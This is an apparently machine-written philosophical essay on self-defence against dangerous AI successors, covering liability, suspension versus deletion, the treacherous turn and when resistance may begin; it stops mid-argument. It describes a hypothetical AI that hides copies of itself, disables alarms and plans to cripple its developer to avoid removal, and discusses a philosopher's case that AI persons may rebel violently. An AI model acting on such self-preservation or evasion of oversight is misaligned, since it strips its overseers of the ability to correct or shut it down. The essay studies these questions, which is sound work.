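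A lot depends on whether the system has moral status. If it has none, deleting it does not wrong it, and the developer need only consider what people would lose. Nobody can be sure that a system lacks moral status. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a research group's review of recent work, cites estimates of at least 4.5% for the chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and of 50% for 2050. These numbers are little better than guesses, but a developer who accepted them would have to consider whether deletion might wrong the system.

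### The conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses the first three of these conditions at length. The fourth comes mainly from law.

- Liability. Someone is liable to a defensive harm if, in the circumstances, he has no right against it. He then has no complaint about the harm and normally may not fight back.
- Necessity. Defenders must compare the means available to them, allowing for how likely each is to work, and use the least harmful.
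- Proportionality. The harm must not be excessive for the good it achieves. If the only way to stop a slap is to kill the attacker, the victim has to put up with the slap.
- Imminence. The attack must be about to happen.

Under the necessity condition, harm to someone who is liable to it counts for less than harm to someone who is not. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, Jeff McMahan considers a victim who can either break his attacker's arm or injure a bystander less severely. The victim should break the arm, because the attacker, unlike the bystander, has made himself liable to that harm. Similarly, if a dangerous AI system is liable, its operators should wipe it rather than black out a city to stop it.

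Harming someone can also be justified even if that person is not liable to be harmed. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, because one death is a much lesser evil than five. Because the one person keeps his right not to be killed, the good has to far exceed the harm, and many people think someone would owe compensation for his death.

### Threats that are not at fault

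Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, asks whether an attacker has to be at fault for you to defend yourself against him. In her first case, a driver who hates you chases you around a meadow in a truck. You may blow up the truck with your antitank gun, unless shouting a warning would be enough to stop him. In the second, a villain has injected the driver with a drug that has made him temporarily crazy, and Thomson thinks you may still fire. In the third, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above your deck. He will crush you unless you shift your awning, which will deflect him onto the road below. Thomson thinks you may shift it, even though he isn't attacking you or doing anything at all. She concludes that neither fault nor aggression explains why you may defend yourself. As the encyclopedia summarises her account, you may do so because each of these people will otherwise violate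 your right not to be killed.

An AI system that endangers people because of its training is much like the drugged driver. It may attack with great skill, but it didn't choose the training that gave it its goals, and on Thomson's view people may still stop it. The comparison is less favourable to the developer, who resembles the villain who injected the driver, whereas Thomson's defender had nothing to do with the drug.

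McMahan thinks people are liable only for threats they are morally responsible for, though they need not be to blame. His best-known example is a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car. She knew driving was risky and chose to do it, so the pedestrian she is about to hit may kill her to save himself. Someone who falls down a well onto another person made no such choice and is not liable. Nor is someone acting under a temporary delusion.

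It is unclear which side of this line a trained system falls on. Michael Otsuka, who holds a similar view, requires that the threatener be of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that they are dangerous. A capable AI system might meet all three conditions. It would not have chosen its goals, but people don't choose their upbringing either. But its training might have left it unable to see that killing is wrong, or unable to act on that thought. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) describes the "minimally responsible threatener", who bears some responsibility for a threat without being culpable. The category includes humans in a similar position, whose cognitive impairments make it prohibitively difficult to recognise and act on what morality requires.

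If a single system threatened everyone on Earth, this dispute would hardly matter, because destroying it would be much the lesser evil even if it were as innocent as the man on the cliff. The dispute matters more when the threat is smaller or when the successor consists of many machines, perhaps millions of running copies. If the copies are liable, many philosophers would compare the victim's life with each attacker's separately, so one innocent person could permissibly kill any number of them. Trained copies would not be fully culpable, and the encyclopedia notes that this conclusion is especially hard to accept for such attackers. If the copies are not liable, defenders have to count their combined losses, which could be too great to justify stopping a small threat.

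Jonathan Quong's further justification is that people may give extra weight to their own lives and the lives of those close to them. Like Panickssery's preference for her own kind, this justification is available to both sides, so a threatener who isn't liable may fight back.

### A system that could attack but has not

Self-defence always relies on a prediction. Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that defenders act before the attack they are responding to, yet almost no one writing on the subject says how probable an attack must be to justify defence. Thomson also leaves aside cases in which the harm is not certain. This gap is serious for AI because people disagree enormously about how likely an attack is.

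The law has partly filled the gap by requiring imminence. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) asks why. If force is the only way to prevent an attack, also requiring the attack to be close can only stop people from saving themselves. Suppose a kidnapper intends to kill his hostage on Friday, and her only chance to escape is to hit him while he sleeps on Monday. It would be absurd to make her wait. The best defence of the requirement is that frightened people are bad at judging when force is necessary. As an attack gets closer, the evidence improves and fewer alternatives remain, so imminence is a rough check on their judgement. The requirement should be dropped when waiting would remove the last means of defence, but someone has to show that it would.

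International law takes its standard for self-defence from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837, a force from Canada crossed the Niagara River, seized the ship and burned it. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

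Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that this is too strict, because it may make a state wait until it is too late to act well. He would allow a first strike against a "sufficient threat". The enemy must have shown an intent to injure and must be preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 met this test, whether or not Egypt was about to invade, but that a rival's growing power alone would not justify a strike.

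Suppose the developer's new system, which finds holes in networks faster than the security staff can, shows no sign of intending to use them against anyone. Both standards forbid treating it as an attacker, *Caroline* because there is plenty of time to deliberate and Walzer because there is no hostile intent. Now suppose the staff discover that it has hidden copies of itself on outside servers, disabled the alarms that would have revealed them, and drafted a plan for crippling the company if anyone tries to remove it. It has attacked nobody, and an attack might be months away, so *Caroline* still forbids force. Walzer's test would probably allow it, because the plan and the copies are evidence of intent and preparation, and the system will be harder to remove next month. Dangerous systems might not reveal themselves like this, however.

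Both standards are about wars between states, in which the first strike kills people. Switching off a machine on your own premises is much less drastic. Doctors can quarantine disease carriers who have never tried to hurt anyone, and a developer can likewise suspend the first version of this system on suspicion alone. The case for waiting is much stronger when the defensive act would be violent or irreversible.

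### When the defender made the threat

Defenders can be responsible for having so few options. The encyclopedia describes a victim who destroys his own Taser during an attack, so that he can save himself only by shooting the attacker dead. It seems odd to call the killing necessary when he made it so. A milder version arises if he left the Taser at home knowing that an attack was likely. An AI developer can gradually put itself in the same position by neglecting research on containing and correcting its system, and by selling the system to customers who come to rely on it, until destroying the system is the only defence left.

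Jonas Haeg argues that a defender's past choices matter only when the attacker is not culpable. Even then, they make defence harder to justify but don't forbid it. This seems about right for AI. A system that is dangerous because of its training is not very culpable, if at all, so a developer that gave up gentler options needs a stronger justification for destroying the system, but it need not let the system kill anyone.

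A defender who provokes an attack has a weaker claim to self-defence. Kimberly Ferzan thinks that a man who insults his rival's mother so that the rival will try to punch him, and he can punch back, loses his right to defend himself against that punch. A company that tormented a system to get an excuse for deleting it would be in the same position. Safety testers also tempt systems to misbehave, but they do it to learn what the systems would do, and they can arrange the test so that nobody gets hurt.

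All of this affects the developer's right to defend itself but has little bearing on anyone else's. Most of the eight billion people whom a successor might threaten had no part in training it. They keep their full right of defence, and others may act on their behalf, so a negligent company can still be justified in shutting down its system to protect the public. Its negligence matters more in deciding who should bear the losses. McMahan thinks that if a loss has to fall on one of several people responsible for a threat, it should fall on the most responsible. Here that is the developer, so it should accept lost revenue or expensive containment before it imposes a loss on the system.

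### What creators owe

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that a creation can have a legitimate complaint about being killed even though it owes its existence to its maker. They imagine a robot as intelligent and conscious as a human, which cost $1,000 to build and costs $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects to being killed for a magazine, the owner calls it ungrateful and says that it has had two good years it would otherwise not have had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday so that they can buy a boat. The couple would never have had the boy if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, and he was happy for eight years, but neither fact excuses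 them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who create such a being owe it more than they would owe a stranger, because they choose to bring it into the world and often choose its character too, perhaps including how happy it is by default. The creators' relationship to it may be most like a parent's, or like a god's if the being lives in a simulation they control.

These examples involve killing for convenience, so they don't show that a creator must submit to an attack. A father may restrain a violent son, and may even kill him if nothing else will save the rest of the family. But we would expect him to try harder than a stranger would to find another way, and to accept more risk to himself while he looked. Creators' duties thus make the necessity condition more demanding, but they don't entitle the father to accept risks on his neighbours' behalf.

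Creators could try to avoid the conflict by building systems that want only to serve. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) oppose this in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, arguing that AI deserving the same consideration as humans should have self-respect. Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, arguing that AI persons must be free to reject human values and to rebel, even violently, if people oppress them badly enough. His main example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is perfectly content to live for the child she serves. He considers creating her an atrocity because her designers gave her the intelligence to value herself as an equal but withheld the feelings she would need to do so. He accepts that classical utilitarians will disagree, since a world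 full of delighted servants contains a great deal of pleasure.

If Schwitzgebel is right, some AI rebellions would be justified, and systems fighting real oppression would not be liable to defensive harm. Their resistance would still have to be proportionate. An oppressed system might be entitled to break out of a laboratory, but hardly to kill billions of people who had never oppressed it. Schwitzgebel admits that an unaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction, and he offers people who build AI persons no assurance that this won't happen. For anyone who accepts both his ethics and the risk, the sensible policy is not to build such persons yet.

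Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, reach a similar conclusion by considering how developers would make a system safe. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company makes in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. Before she can think coherently, Emma goes through a long period of trial and error in which her experiences resemble dreaming or psychosis. The company then applies standard safety techniques, including confining her, monitoring her and changing her goals. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which aligning such a system could wrong it, including destroying it, deceiving it and making it suffer. They think developers should delay until they have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

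The case of Emma is persuasive because she works so much like a human brain. The same argument is weaker for the successors of today's language models, which resemble people mostly in what they say. Bradley and Saad reply that a non-negligible chance of moral status requires moral consideration. That is fair, but it doesn't tell us how much a developer should sacrifice for a small chance. Moret (2025), in *AI Welfare Risks*, also thinks that near-future systems may have welfare, and that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could harm them. He describes the tension between AI welfare and safety as partial. These possible harms don't imply that AI systems would do better if humans lost. In the forum discussion *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, a participant reports Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares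 have the same worry about other minds.

Safety measures might harm the system, which also makes it harder to choose the least harmful defence. If the system has moral status, forcibly retraining it to care about different things could harm it more than switching it off.

### Suspend or delete?

In the earlier example of the system that hid copies of itself, suppose the staff have found and stopped the copies and are fairly confident there are no others. They can now suspend the system, by stopping it everywhere and storing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves) on a disconnected drive, or they can delete the weights. Either step ends the immediate danger. Only deletion is permanent, so if the two are equally safe, the necessity condition requires suspension.

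Storing a system's weights may be less safe than destroying them, and defenders are allowed to take this into account. The encyclopedia gives the example of a victim who has a 90% chance of surviving if he kills his attacker and a 10% chance if he breaks the attacker's arm. Most people would say he needs to kill, but they might not if breaking the arm gave him a 70% chance. With humanity at stake, however, even a tiny difference matters. If storing the weights raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one in a million, the expected loss would be about 8,000 lives, far too many to risk for the sake of one system.

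The argument for suspension depends on whether deletion would make people safer, and often it wouldn't. The developer would still have the data and code to train a similar system, and its rivals might be close to building one. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of why the system hid copies of itself, which engineers need to make the next system different. Keeping the weights could therefore reduce the total risk. Deletion also can't be reversed if the developer later discovers that the hidden copies resulted from a bug or that the system was conscious, while a suspended system can still be deleted if storage proves unsafe.

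For these reasons, the necessity requirement favours suspension over deletion, but only while the developer can keep the system suspended. If thieves were about to take the drive that stores it, or if staff kept finding reasons to restart it, deletion might be the only defence that worked.

Suspension can also do harm. If nobody ever reviews the case, suspension is hard to distinguish from slow deletion. It may also fail to preserve what matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if a being splits into five near-identical copies and one dies ten minutes later, this is less of a tragedy than the death of a unique being. The longer a copy has run and built up its own memories, the less a backup of the original makes up for its loss. The developer should therefore save the running copies' memories along with the weights, and set a date for deciding what to do with them. It should pay for the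 storage because it made the threat.

### Violence against developers

If people may destroy a dangerous system, the argument that they may also attack the people building it is not silly. The encyclopedia describes a killer who fires arrows that one accomplice has made and another has poisoned. If the victim could save herself only by shooting one of the accomplices, most people would say she may. Someone who believes that a company is building a machine that will kill everyone may see its engineers in the same way, and may think that no number of them could outweigh humanity.

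Unlike accomplices who know they are helping a murderer, most engineers believe their work is safe or beneficial, or that a less careful company would do it if they didn't. That makes them more like McMahan's careful driver, although some may be reckless. Philosophers disagree about whether even the careful driver is liable. Many employees also contribute very little to any eventual danger, and a bomb would kill them along with bystanders such as cleaners and visitors.

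Violence of this kind would also fail the necessity condition. Opponents of AI development can campaign for laws, sue, protest, strike, resign or publish what they know. These methods are slow and may fail, but violence is unlikely to work at all. If someone killed a company's leading researchers, others would take over their work, rival companies would carry on and governments would protect the industry. A harm that doesn't avert a threat cannot be necessary for averting it. Some philosophers make an exception for a victim who fights back with no hope of success, on the grounds that this defends his honour. But they have in mind people already surrounded by killers, and programmers working in an office don't pose that kind of immediate threat.

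Uncertainty also makes violence harder to justify as proportionate, because the deaths would be certain and the benefit speculative. Multiplying a small chance of success by eight billion lives doesn't show that violence is proportionate, since anyone with a frightening enough forecast could justify almost anything this way. Someone who believed that AI would soon cure most diseases could use the same calculation to justify killing the people who want to stop AI. The encyclopedia also discusses whether defenders need the consent of those they defend. On one view, they may not count the benefit to people who validly refuse. Many people would refuse to have anyone murder on their behalf, so on that view an attacker could not count the benefit to all eight billion people.

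Prominent advocates of a halt reject this kind of violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky is sometimes accused of encouraging it because of his March 2023 article in *Time*, which proposed an international ban on large training runs and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how governments should enforce an agreement, and he has repeatedly said that individual violence is wrong and would not stop AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, tells its members to protest peacefully. Stop AI, a smaller group, has blockaded OpenAI's offices but describes its methods as nonviolent.

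Yudkowsky's distinction is reasonable, because states can announce a rule in advance, inspect suspected sites, warn offenders and give them time to comply, none of which a lone attacker can do. But an airstrike must still meet the same conditions. It would be easier to justify against an empty building after repeated warnings than against a staffed laboratory, and easier against a country that could not respond with nuclear weapons.

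## Must resistance wait until the successor can do harm?

The airstrikes that Yudkowsky would have governments threaten would enforce a ban on systems that have hurt nobody, most of which nobody has built yet. It can sound odd to call this resistance. The timing argument turns that feeling into a claim about when resistance can begin:

1. To resist a successor is to act against a threat that it poses.
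2. A system poses a threat only once it has the capacity to harm.
3. So people can resist a successor only after it has acquired the capacity to harm.

If this is right, all successful resistance has to happen in the interval between the capacity to harm and the capacity to prevail.

Someone who says that we can't resist a successor yet may mean that resistance would make no sense, that it would be wrong, that we wouldn't know what to resist, or that nobody would join us. These are separate arguments, and some may be sound even if others aren't.

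### Four arguments in one

In its conceptual form, the argument is that resistance needs an opponent, and there is no opponent until there is a threat. This is true of fighting, but villagers can oppose a dam before it is built. If refusing to build counts as resistance, premise 1 is false. Premise 2 is also doubtful, since police intervene when they find a half-built bomb, even though it can't go off yet. A defender of the argument could reserve the word "resist" for fighting, but the conclusion would then be about the use of a word and would not help anyone decide whether to build the system.

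The moral argument for waiting is that force is justified only against an imminent threat, and a system that cannot yet do harm does not pose one. Ethics and law do treat imminence as a check on violence, though a rough one. But a company that declines to train a model uses no force, and it needs no more justification than a couple who decide not to have children. The argument therefore limits only violent early resistance, such as bombing a laboratory or enforcing a ban with soldiers.

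The evidential form of the argument for waiting is harder to dismiss. Before a system can do harm, nobody can tell whether it is dangerous, and people need a reason to refuse a useful machine just as they need a reason to attack one. Still, people who cannot tell the dangerous systems from the safe ones can refuse them all. The question is then whether avoiding the dangerous systems is worth losing the safe ones. The argument also depends on waiting to show people which systems are dangerous, and it may not.

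The political form is a prediction that nobody will act until somebody gets hurt. It may well be accurate, and counting refusal as resistance doesn't refute it. One reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, mentions a small exception, the US government's pause on the rollout of Fable, an Anthropic model, though delaying one product is far less than refusing to build successors. But a minister who says she can't act because nobody will is giving a poor reason, since the prediction is partly about what she herself will do, and the same is true of anyone else who could act.

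### The case for waiting

Hanson has argued for years that people should put off most work on AI risk. His argument is mainly about spending effort well, and he makes no claim about what resistance means. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said that people will know more about the problem later and that resources saved now will have grown by then. He thinks people should wait to deal with most problems until they appear in a substantial form. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 being told to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, and said it would have been crazy to set up a field of study for such problems so far ahead.

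Hanson made his fullest case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2022. He argues that most of the harm people do to each other comes through their roles, such as employer, landlord or soldier, and that competition limits this harm, because you can leave a bad employer and one army holds back another. He expects AIs to take over these roles gradually, with rival AIs to check them and AI advisers to help the humans. If an AI that scheduled a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole firm or army might stop obeying its owners and do real damage before they could cut off its resources. But the world has long experience of coups by managers and generals, and Hanson thinks the usual precautions mostly work. He would rely on liability insurance where bystanders could get hurt.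 He also argues that controlling past systems has usually depended on knowing in detail how they do their work, and nobody has that knowledge about systems that don't exist. Reason (2023) quotes him asking why anyone would design controls now, before we know much about how future AIs will fail.

Hanson accepts that he would be wrong if one system could leap from ordinary to unbeatable without warning. People would then have to act before the leap, and since nobody could predict when it would come, they would have to act now. Even if the average wait were two centuries, with the same chance every year, the chance of a leap next year would be half a percent, which he admits is high enough to do something about. But he doesn't expect progress to be so "lumpy". In academic research, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the best locomotives improved quite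 smoothly from about 1800 onwards.

Some of this is out of date. In 2019 Hanson thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and in 2022 he could still say that we had only vague ideas of what much more important AIs would look like. Developers now know a lot about systems that write software and break into networks, so by Hanson's own standard it may be time to work on controlling them. His rule also allows people to start earlier than the timing argument does, because a problem can appear in substantial form in a system too weak to hurt anybody, as it would in the taxi scheduler.

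Gradual progress might not make waiting safe, either. In *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a commenter points out that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano does not expect progress to come in large jumps but still worries about AI coups. Tivy argues that the outcome depends on which side ends up more capable, regardless of how fast the machines improve. Gradual progress gives people more time to act, but they still have to use it. A company could rely on a system a little more each month for ten years without stopping ever seeming worth the disruption.

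In the 2026 Overcoming Bias post *this time is always different*, Hanson argues more broadly that people have often blocked a big change in some region for a time, and that on average those regions did badly as a result. So he wants concrete reasons to think that AI is worse than the other changes people have feared. He regards AIs as our descendants and thinks we should expect them to differ from us and to win conflicts with us, though he doesn't expect them to kill us. He adds that a committee powerful enough to enforce a global pause would itself be frightening, and that people would learn little during a pause because most of what they know about AI comes from using it.

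The point about learning is a good one, and anyone who wants an early halt has to say what it is for. But people could still use and study existing systems during a halt. The historical record is less persuasive. A reader asked Overcoming Bias which blocked changes the post meant, was told that nuclear energy was the classic example, and replied that the United States, China and France each run dozens of reactors. Another commenter objected that the record consists of regions that held back while others went ahead, which is a poor guide to a pause that everyone joins. The record also cannot include a change that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be here to count it.

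### De Garis and the first strike

Hugo de Garis, who spent his career trying to build artificial brains, predicted that opponents of such work would not wait until the machines could do harm. His book draft *The Artilect War* (2001) uses "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a person. He expects humanity to split over whether to build artilects. The Cosmists want to build them, and regard doing so as the destiny of the species and almost a religion. The Terrans want to prevent it. A later paper with the same title adds the Cyborgs, who hope to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains, and whom the Terrans would treat as Cosmists.

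The Terrans argue that artilects might respect humans as their parents, but nobody could be sure of it, and they might care about us as little as we care about a mosquito on the arm. The only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build them. And since artilects would defeat humans easily, the Terrans must make what de Garis calls a "first strike" while their opponents are still human and can be beaten. He predicts that they will seize power in a worldwide coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. He expects the Cosmists to have anticipated this and armed themselves, and the war to kill billions.

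De Garis predicts this but does not recommend it. He admits that he was terrified of where his work might lead and continued it out of something like religious awe. His forecast is weak. He gets his death toll by extending a trend from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars, and no war since 1945 has come near that trend. He also reports that audiences at his talks split roughly evenly on whether to build artilects, which shows that people are divided on the question but not that they would kill over it.

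The story does show a gap in the timing argument, because the Terrans are fighting the builders, who exist long before the machines do. But the Terrans need to strike first only if artilects could prevail almost as soon as they existed. If the machines spent years being dangerous but beatable, the Terrans could wait and see, at some risk. And they need to kill people only if nothing milder would stop the building. De Garis doubts that anything milder would, because he expects artificial brains to become the world's largest industry and thinks that neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers.

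De Garis's most useful observation is that people would start to worry late. In the 2001 draft, he imagines families who replace their household robots every few years with cleverer ones. They begin to ask how clever the robots might become only when the robots are nearly as clever as they are. By then the industry is enormous, so the Terrans would gain support while the builders were becoming too strong to stop.

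### Why control is easiest when nobody sees the need

David Collingridge described this pattern in technology generally in 1980, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

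Both halves of the dilemma arise because people learn what a technology does by using it widely, which also makes them depend on it. For example, they learned what cars do to cities by building cities around them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a tension between the conditions that give a society knowledge of a risk and those that give it control, and adds that control takes legal authority and political support as well as technical skill. The developer that has just trained a new system could cancel it in a single meeting before release, but would have little evidence to go on. Two years later, the developer might have excellent evidence, but hospitals and banks might be unable to open without the system.

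Waiting until we know more makes sense only if people can still act on what they learn. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an automated share-trading tool that many firms use. Regulators may need to step in before the harm has fully appeared, because a later intervention, though better informed, may no longer work. On this view, the case for strong action can weaken over time even as the evidence of danger improves.

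Early action can go wrong too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, which had over 100 expert contributors, does not claim to resolve this dilemma.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge more than they engage with his argument. He thought the dilemma could be overcome, and he favoured arrangements that people could adjust as evidence came in. With AI, this could mean releasing systems in stages, keeping staff who can still do the work by hand, and regularly switching the system off to check that people can cope without it. These measures would lengthen the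 time in which people can still correct a system, without requiring anyone to guess which system was dangerous. But Collingridge was writing about technologies that become expensive to change, not ones that might try to prevent the change, so his remedy works only as long as an AI system lets people correct it.

### A test that nobody can run in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares think no one can find out beforehand whether a powerful system will let people correct it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development at the point where a system, or a group of systems, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Engineers can fail, learn and try again before that point, but after it their safety measures have to work the first time. No earlier test can put an AI in the same situation, because it does not see a realistic option of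 taking over until it has passed that point.

Their example is a co-worker, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up and deny him the job, so even if he behaves well, you learn little about what he would do with an army. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once he had given them his power.

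Yudkowsky and Soares consider some ways round the problem. Engineers might trick a weaker AI into believing that it could seize control, and train it not to. But an AI that falls for fake weapons is different from one that builds and understands real ones. Engineers might instead learn to read the AI's mind and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That would depend on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and the theory would be untested on an AI that had such an opportunity. They point out that Newtonian mechanics had passed a huge number of tests but would still have failed anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in the orbit of Mercury.

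Their dividing line is roughly the capacity to prevail, so the interval comes before it. This weakens the evidential form of the timing argument. Someone who waits until systems can do harm will then be observing ones that can hurt people but would lose a war with them. A misaligned system in that position has a good reason to behave well, so the decisive evidence would arrive only when people could no longer use it.

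The best reply comes from an alignment researcher in a forum discussion, *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researcher argues that there will be many generations of Bobs rather than one, each a little more capable than the last and trusted with a little more. They will work as interns, then as managers, and perhaps one will be mayor of a real town. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks this is very unlikely and expects visible failures that grow in size. Humanity might still ignore them, but it would then have missed many chances rather than one. Another participant adds that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new conditions alone do not show that a method will fail.

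Others in the discussion answer that even if AI becomes more capable in small steps, one of those steps will still produce the first system able to take over. Engineers could fix every case of scheming they had ever caught and still miss one in that system. Their monitoring would not face its real test until then, and if it failed, they could not try again.

I think both sides can be right about different kinds of evidence.

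Waiting mostly helps people identify systems that misbehave early, while people can still beat them. People should stop those systems. A system that behaves well may be safe, or it may be holding off until people can no longer beat it, and people can't tell which from its record.

### How long might the interval last?

The time for resistance could run out quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a system needs 16 times as much power to prevail as it needs to do harm, and that its power doubles every four months. It would take four doublings, or 16 months, to go from being able to do harm to being able to prevail. If people took six months to notice that it could do harm and another six to decide what to do, they would have four months left to act.

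New laws would take longer than that. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses how legal institutions generally fail to keep up with technology, which scholars call the "pacing problem". The think tank CFG notes in *The Closing Window for AI Governance* that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass. In this example, a parliament that worked at the same speed and started on the day the system became able to do harm would finish at least 20 months after the system became unbeatable.

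The interval is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, so it depends more on the guess about doubling time than on the guess about how much power a system needs to prevail. If power doubled every six months instead of every four, the interval would grow from 16 months to 24. If humans were twice as hard to beat as the example assumes, they would gain only four months. Even if a system needed 1,000 times as much power to prevail as to harm, the interval would be only about ten doublings, or 40 months.

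The example treats power as a single quantity, but a system might become very good at breaking into networks years before it could run a factory. The example also assumes that human defences don't improve. If people used AI to protect themselves, and the power needed to prevail doubled every eight months as a result, the interval would last 32 months. On the other hand, systems that helped to design their successors could make each doubling faster than the last, and growing dependence on machines could make people easier to beat. If progress is lumpier than Hanson expects, a single training run could cover all four doublings.

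### When is waiting worth the risk?

A second illustration compares stopping now with waiting to see whether a successor turns out to be hostile. Set the value of human survival at 1, and let:

- p be the chance that the successor is hostile;
- s be the chance that a hostile successor shows its hostility in the interval;
- w be the chance that resistance then works;
- B be the value people lose by stopping a harmless successor, as a share of the value of human survival.

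Suppose that stopping now is sure to work. People then lose something only if the successor would have been harmless, so their expected loss is (1 − p)B. If they wait, they lose everything if the successor is hostile and they fail to beat it. They beat it only if it shows itself and resistance then works, which has a chance of sw, so their expected loss is p(1 − sw). Waiting is therefore better when

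p(1 − sw) < (1 − p)B.

Suppose p = 0.1, s = 0.5 and w = 0.6. The left side is 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07, and the right side is 0.9B, so B must exceed about 0.08. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a harmless successor would have to do as much good as saving roughly 620 million lives. Someone might expect that much good if they think AI will cure most diseases, but not if they think it will only improve office software.

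The estimated chance of hostility affects the value of B above which waiting is better far more than the chance of fighting back late does. If late resistance were hopeless, that threshold would be 0.11, so an even chance of a warning and a better than even chance of winning reduce it by less than a third. With p at 0.01 and the other original numbers unchanged, the threshold is 0.007. Two people who agree about the chances of a warning and of winning could therefore still disagree about waiting, because one thinks hostility ten times as likely as the other does.

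Assuming that stopping now is sure to work doesn't change the threshold if a failed attempt would leave people where they would have been had they waited. The assumption matters if failure would itself do harm, for example by starting a civil war like the Erewhonians' or giving a less careful developer the lead. Either would be a reason to wait.

Other omissions count against it. The formula counts no loss from a war that people win, though such a war might kill millions. It also treats stopping as permanent, but people could stop for ten years and then build the successor more safely, losing only part of B. It covers only one decision about one system. If people build ten systems in succession, each with an independent 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one will be hostile is nearly 10%. The formula also omits gradual disempowerment, in which no system ever turns hostile.

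## Do dangerous systems show themselves while they can still be stopped?

People who wait for proof that a successor is hostile are relying on it to reveal its hostility while they can still beat it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it won't, because a system that would lose a fight has good reason to behave well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named this idea the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). For years people argued about it mostly from first principles. Some evidence came in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) broke into several organisations unrelated to their assignments.

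### The treacherous turn

In Bostrom's account, a weak system whose goals people would reject cooperates with them because they would otherwise retrain or delete it. It turns on them only when it is strong enough to win.

He tells a story about how people might come to trust such a system. Early AI systems cause accidents, such as crashes by driverless vehicles, because they are too stupid to avoid them. Smarter versions keep having fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. By the time someone builds a system smart enough to hide its intentions, the people who warn about it have a long record of false alarms.

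A system can turn dangerous without deceiving anyone. Bostrom also imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do that is to be pleasant and useful. Later it works out that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. It has never lied or changed its goal, so a test of its honesty would have missed the danger.

Critics expect some dangerous systems to give themselves away. To carry out a deliberate turn, a system has to realise that people would object to its goals, recognise when they are watching, behave well for as long as necessary and judge correctly when it can win. A mistake in any of these could expose it. If these abilities develop at different rates, some systems will have the motive before they have the skill, and they will make clumsy attempts that people can learn from. The alignment researcher who imagined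 many generations of Bobs expected visible failures for this reason. A weak system may also have a reason to try early, since a poor chance of success now is better than none after it is retrained.

Even if the critics are right, catching the clumsy hostile systems still leaves those that are good at hiding. Suppose developers train 100 systems, of which ten are hostile, and they catch and delete eight of those ten. The warnings have helped a lot, because the hostile share of the remaining systems is about 2% instead of 10%. But the two hostile systems left are the ones that hide well. Developers could also make matters worse if they train away the misbehaviour they see without finding its cause, because this might teach a clumsy system to hide.

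### Can safety measures make the first disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, extend this worry to safety measures in general. They describe a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will fall from higher up and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so you should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

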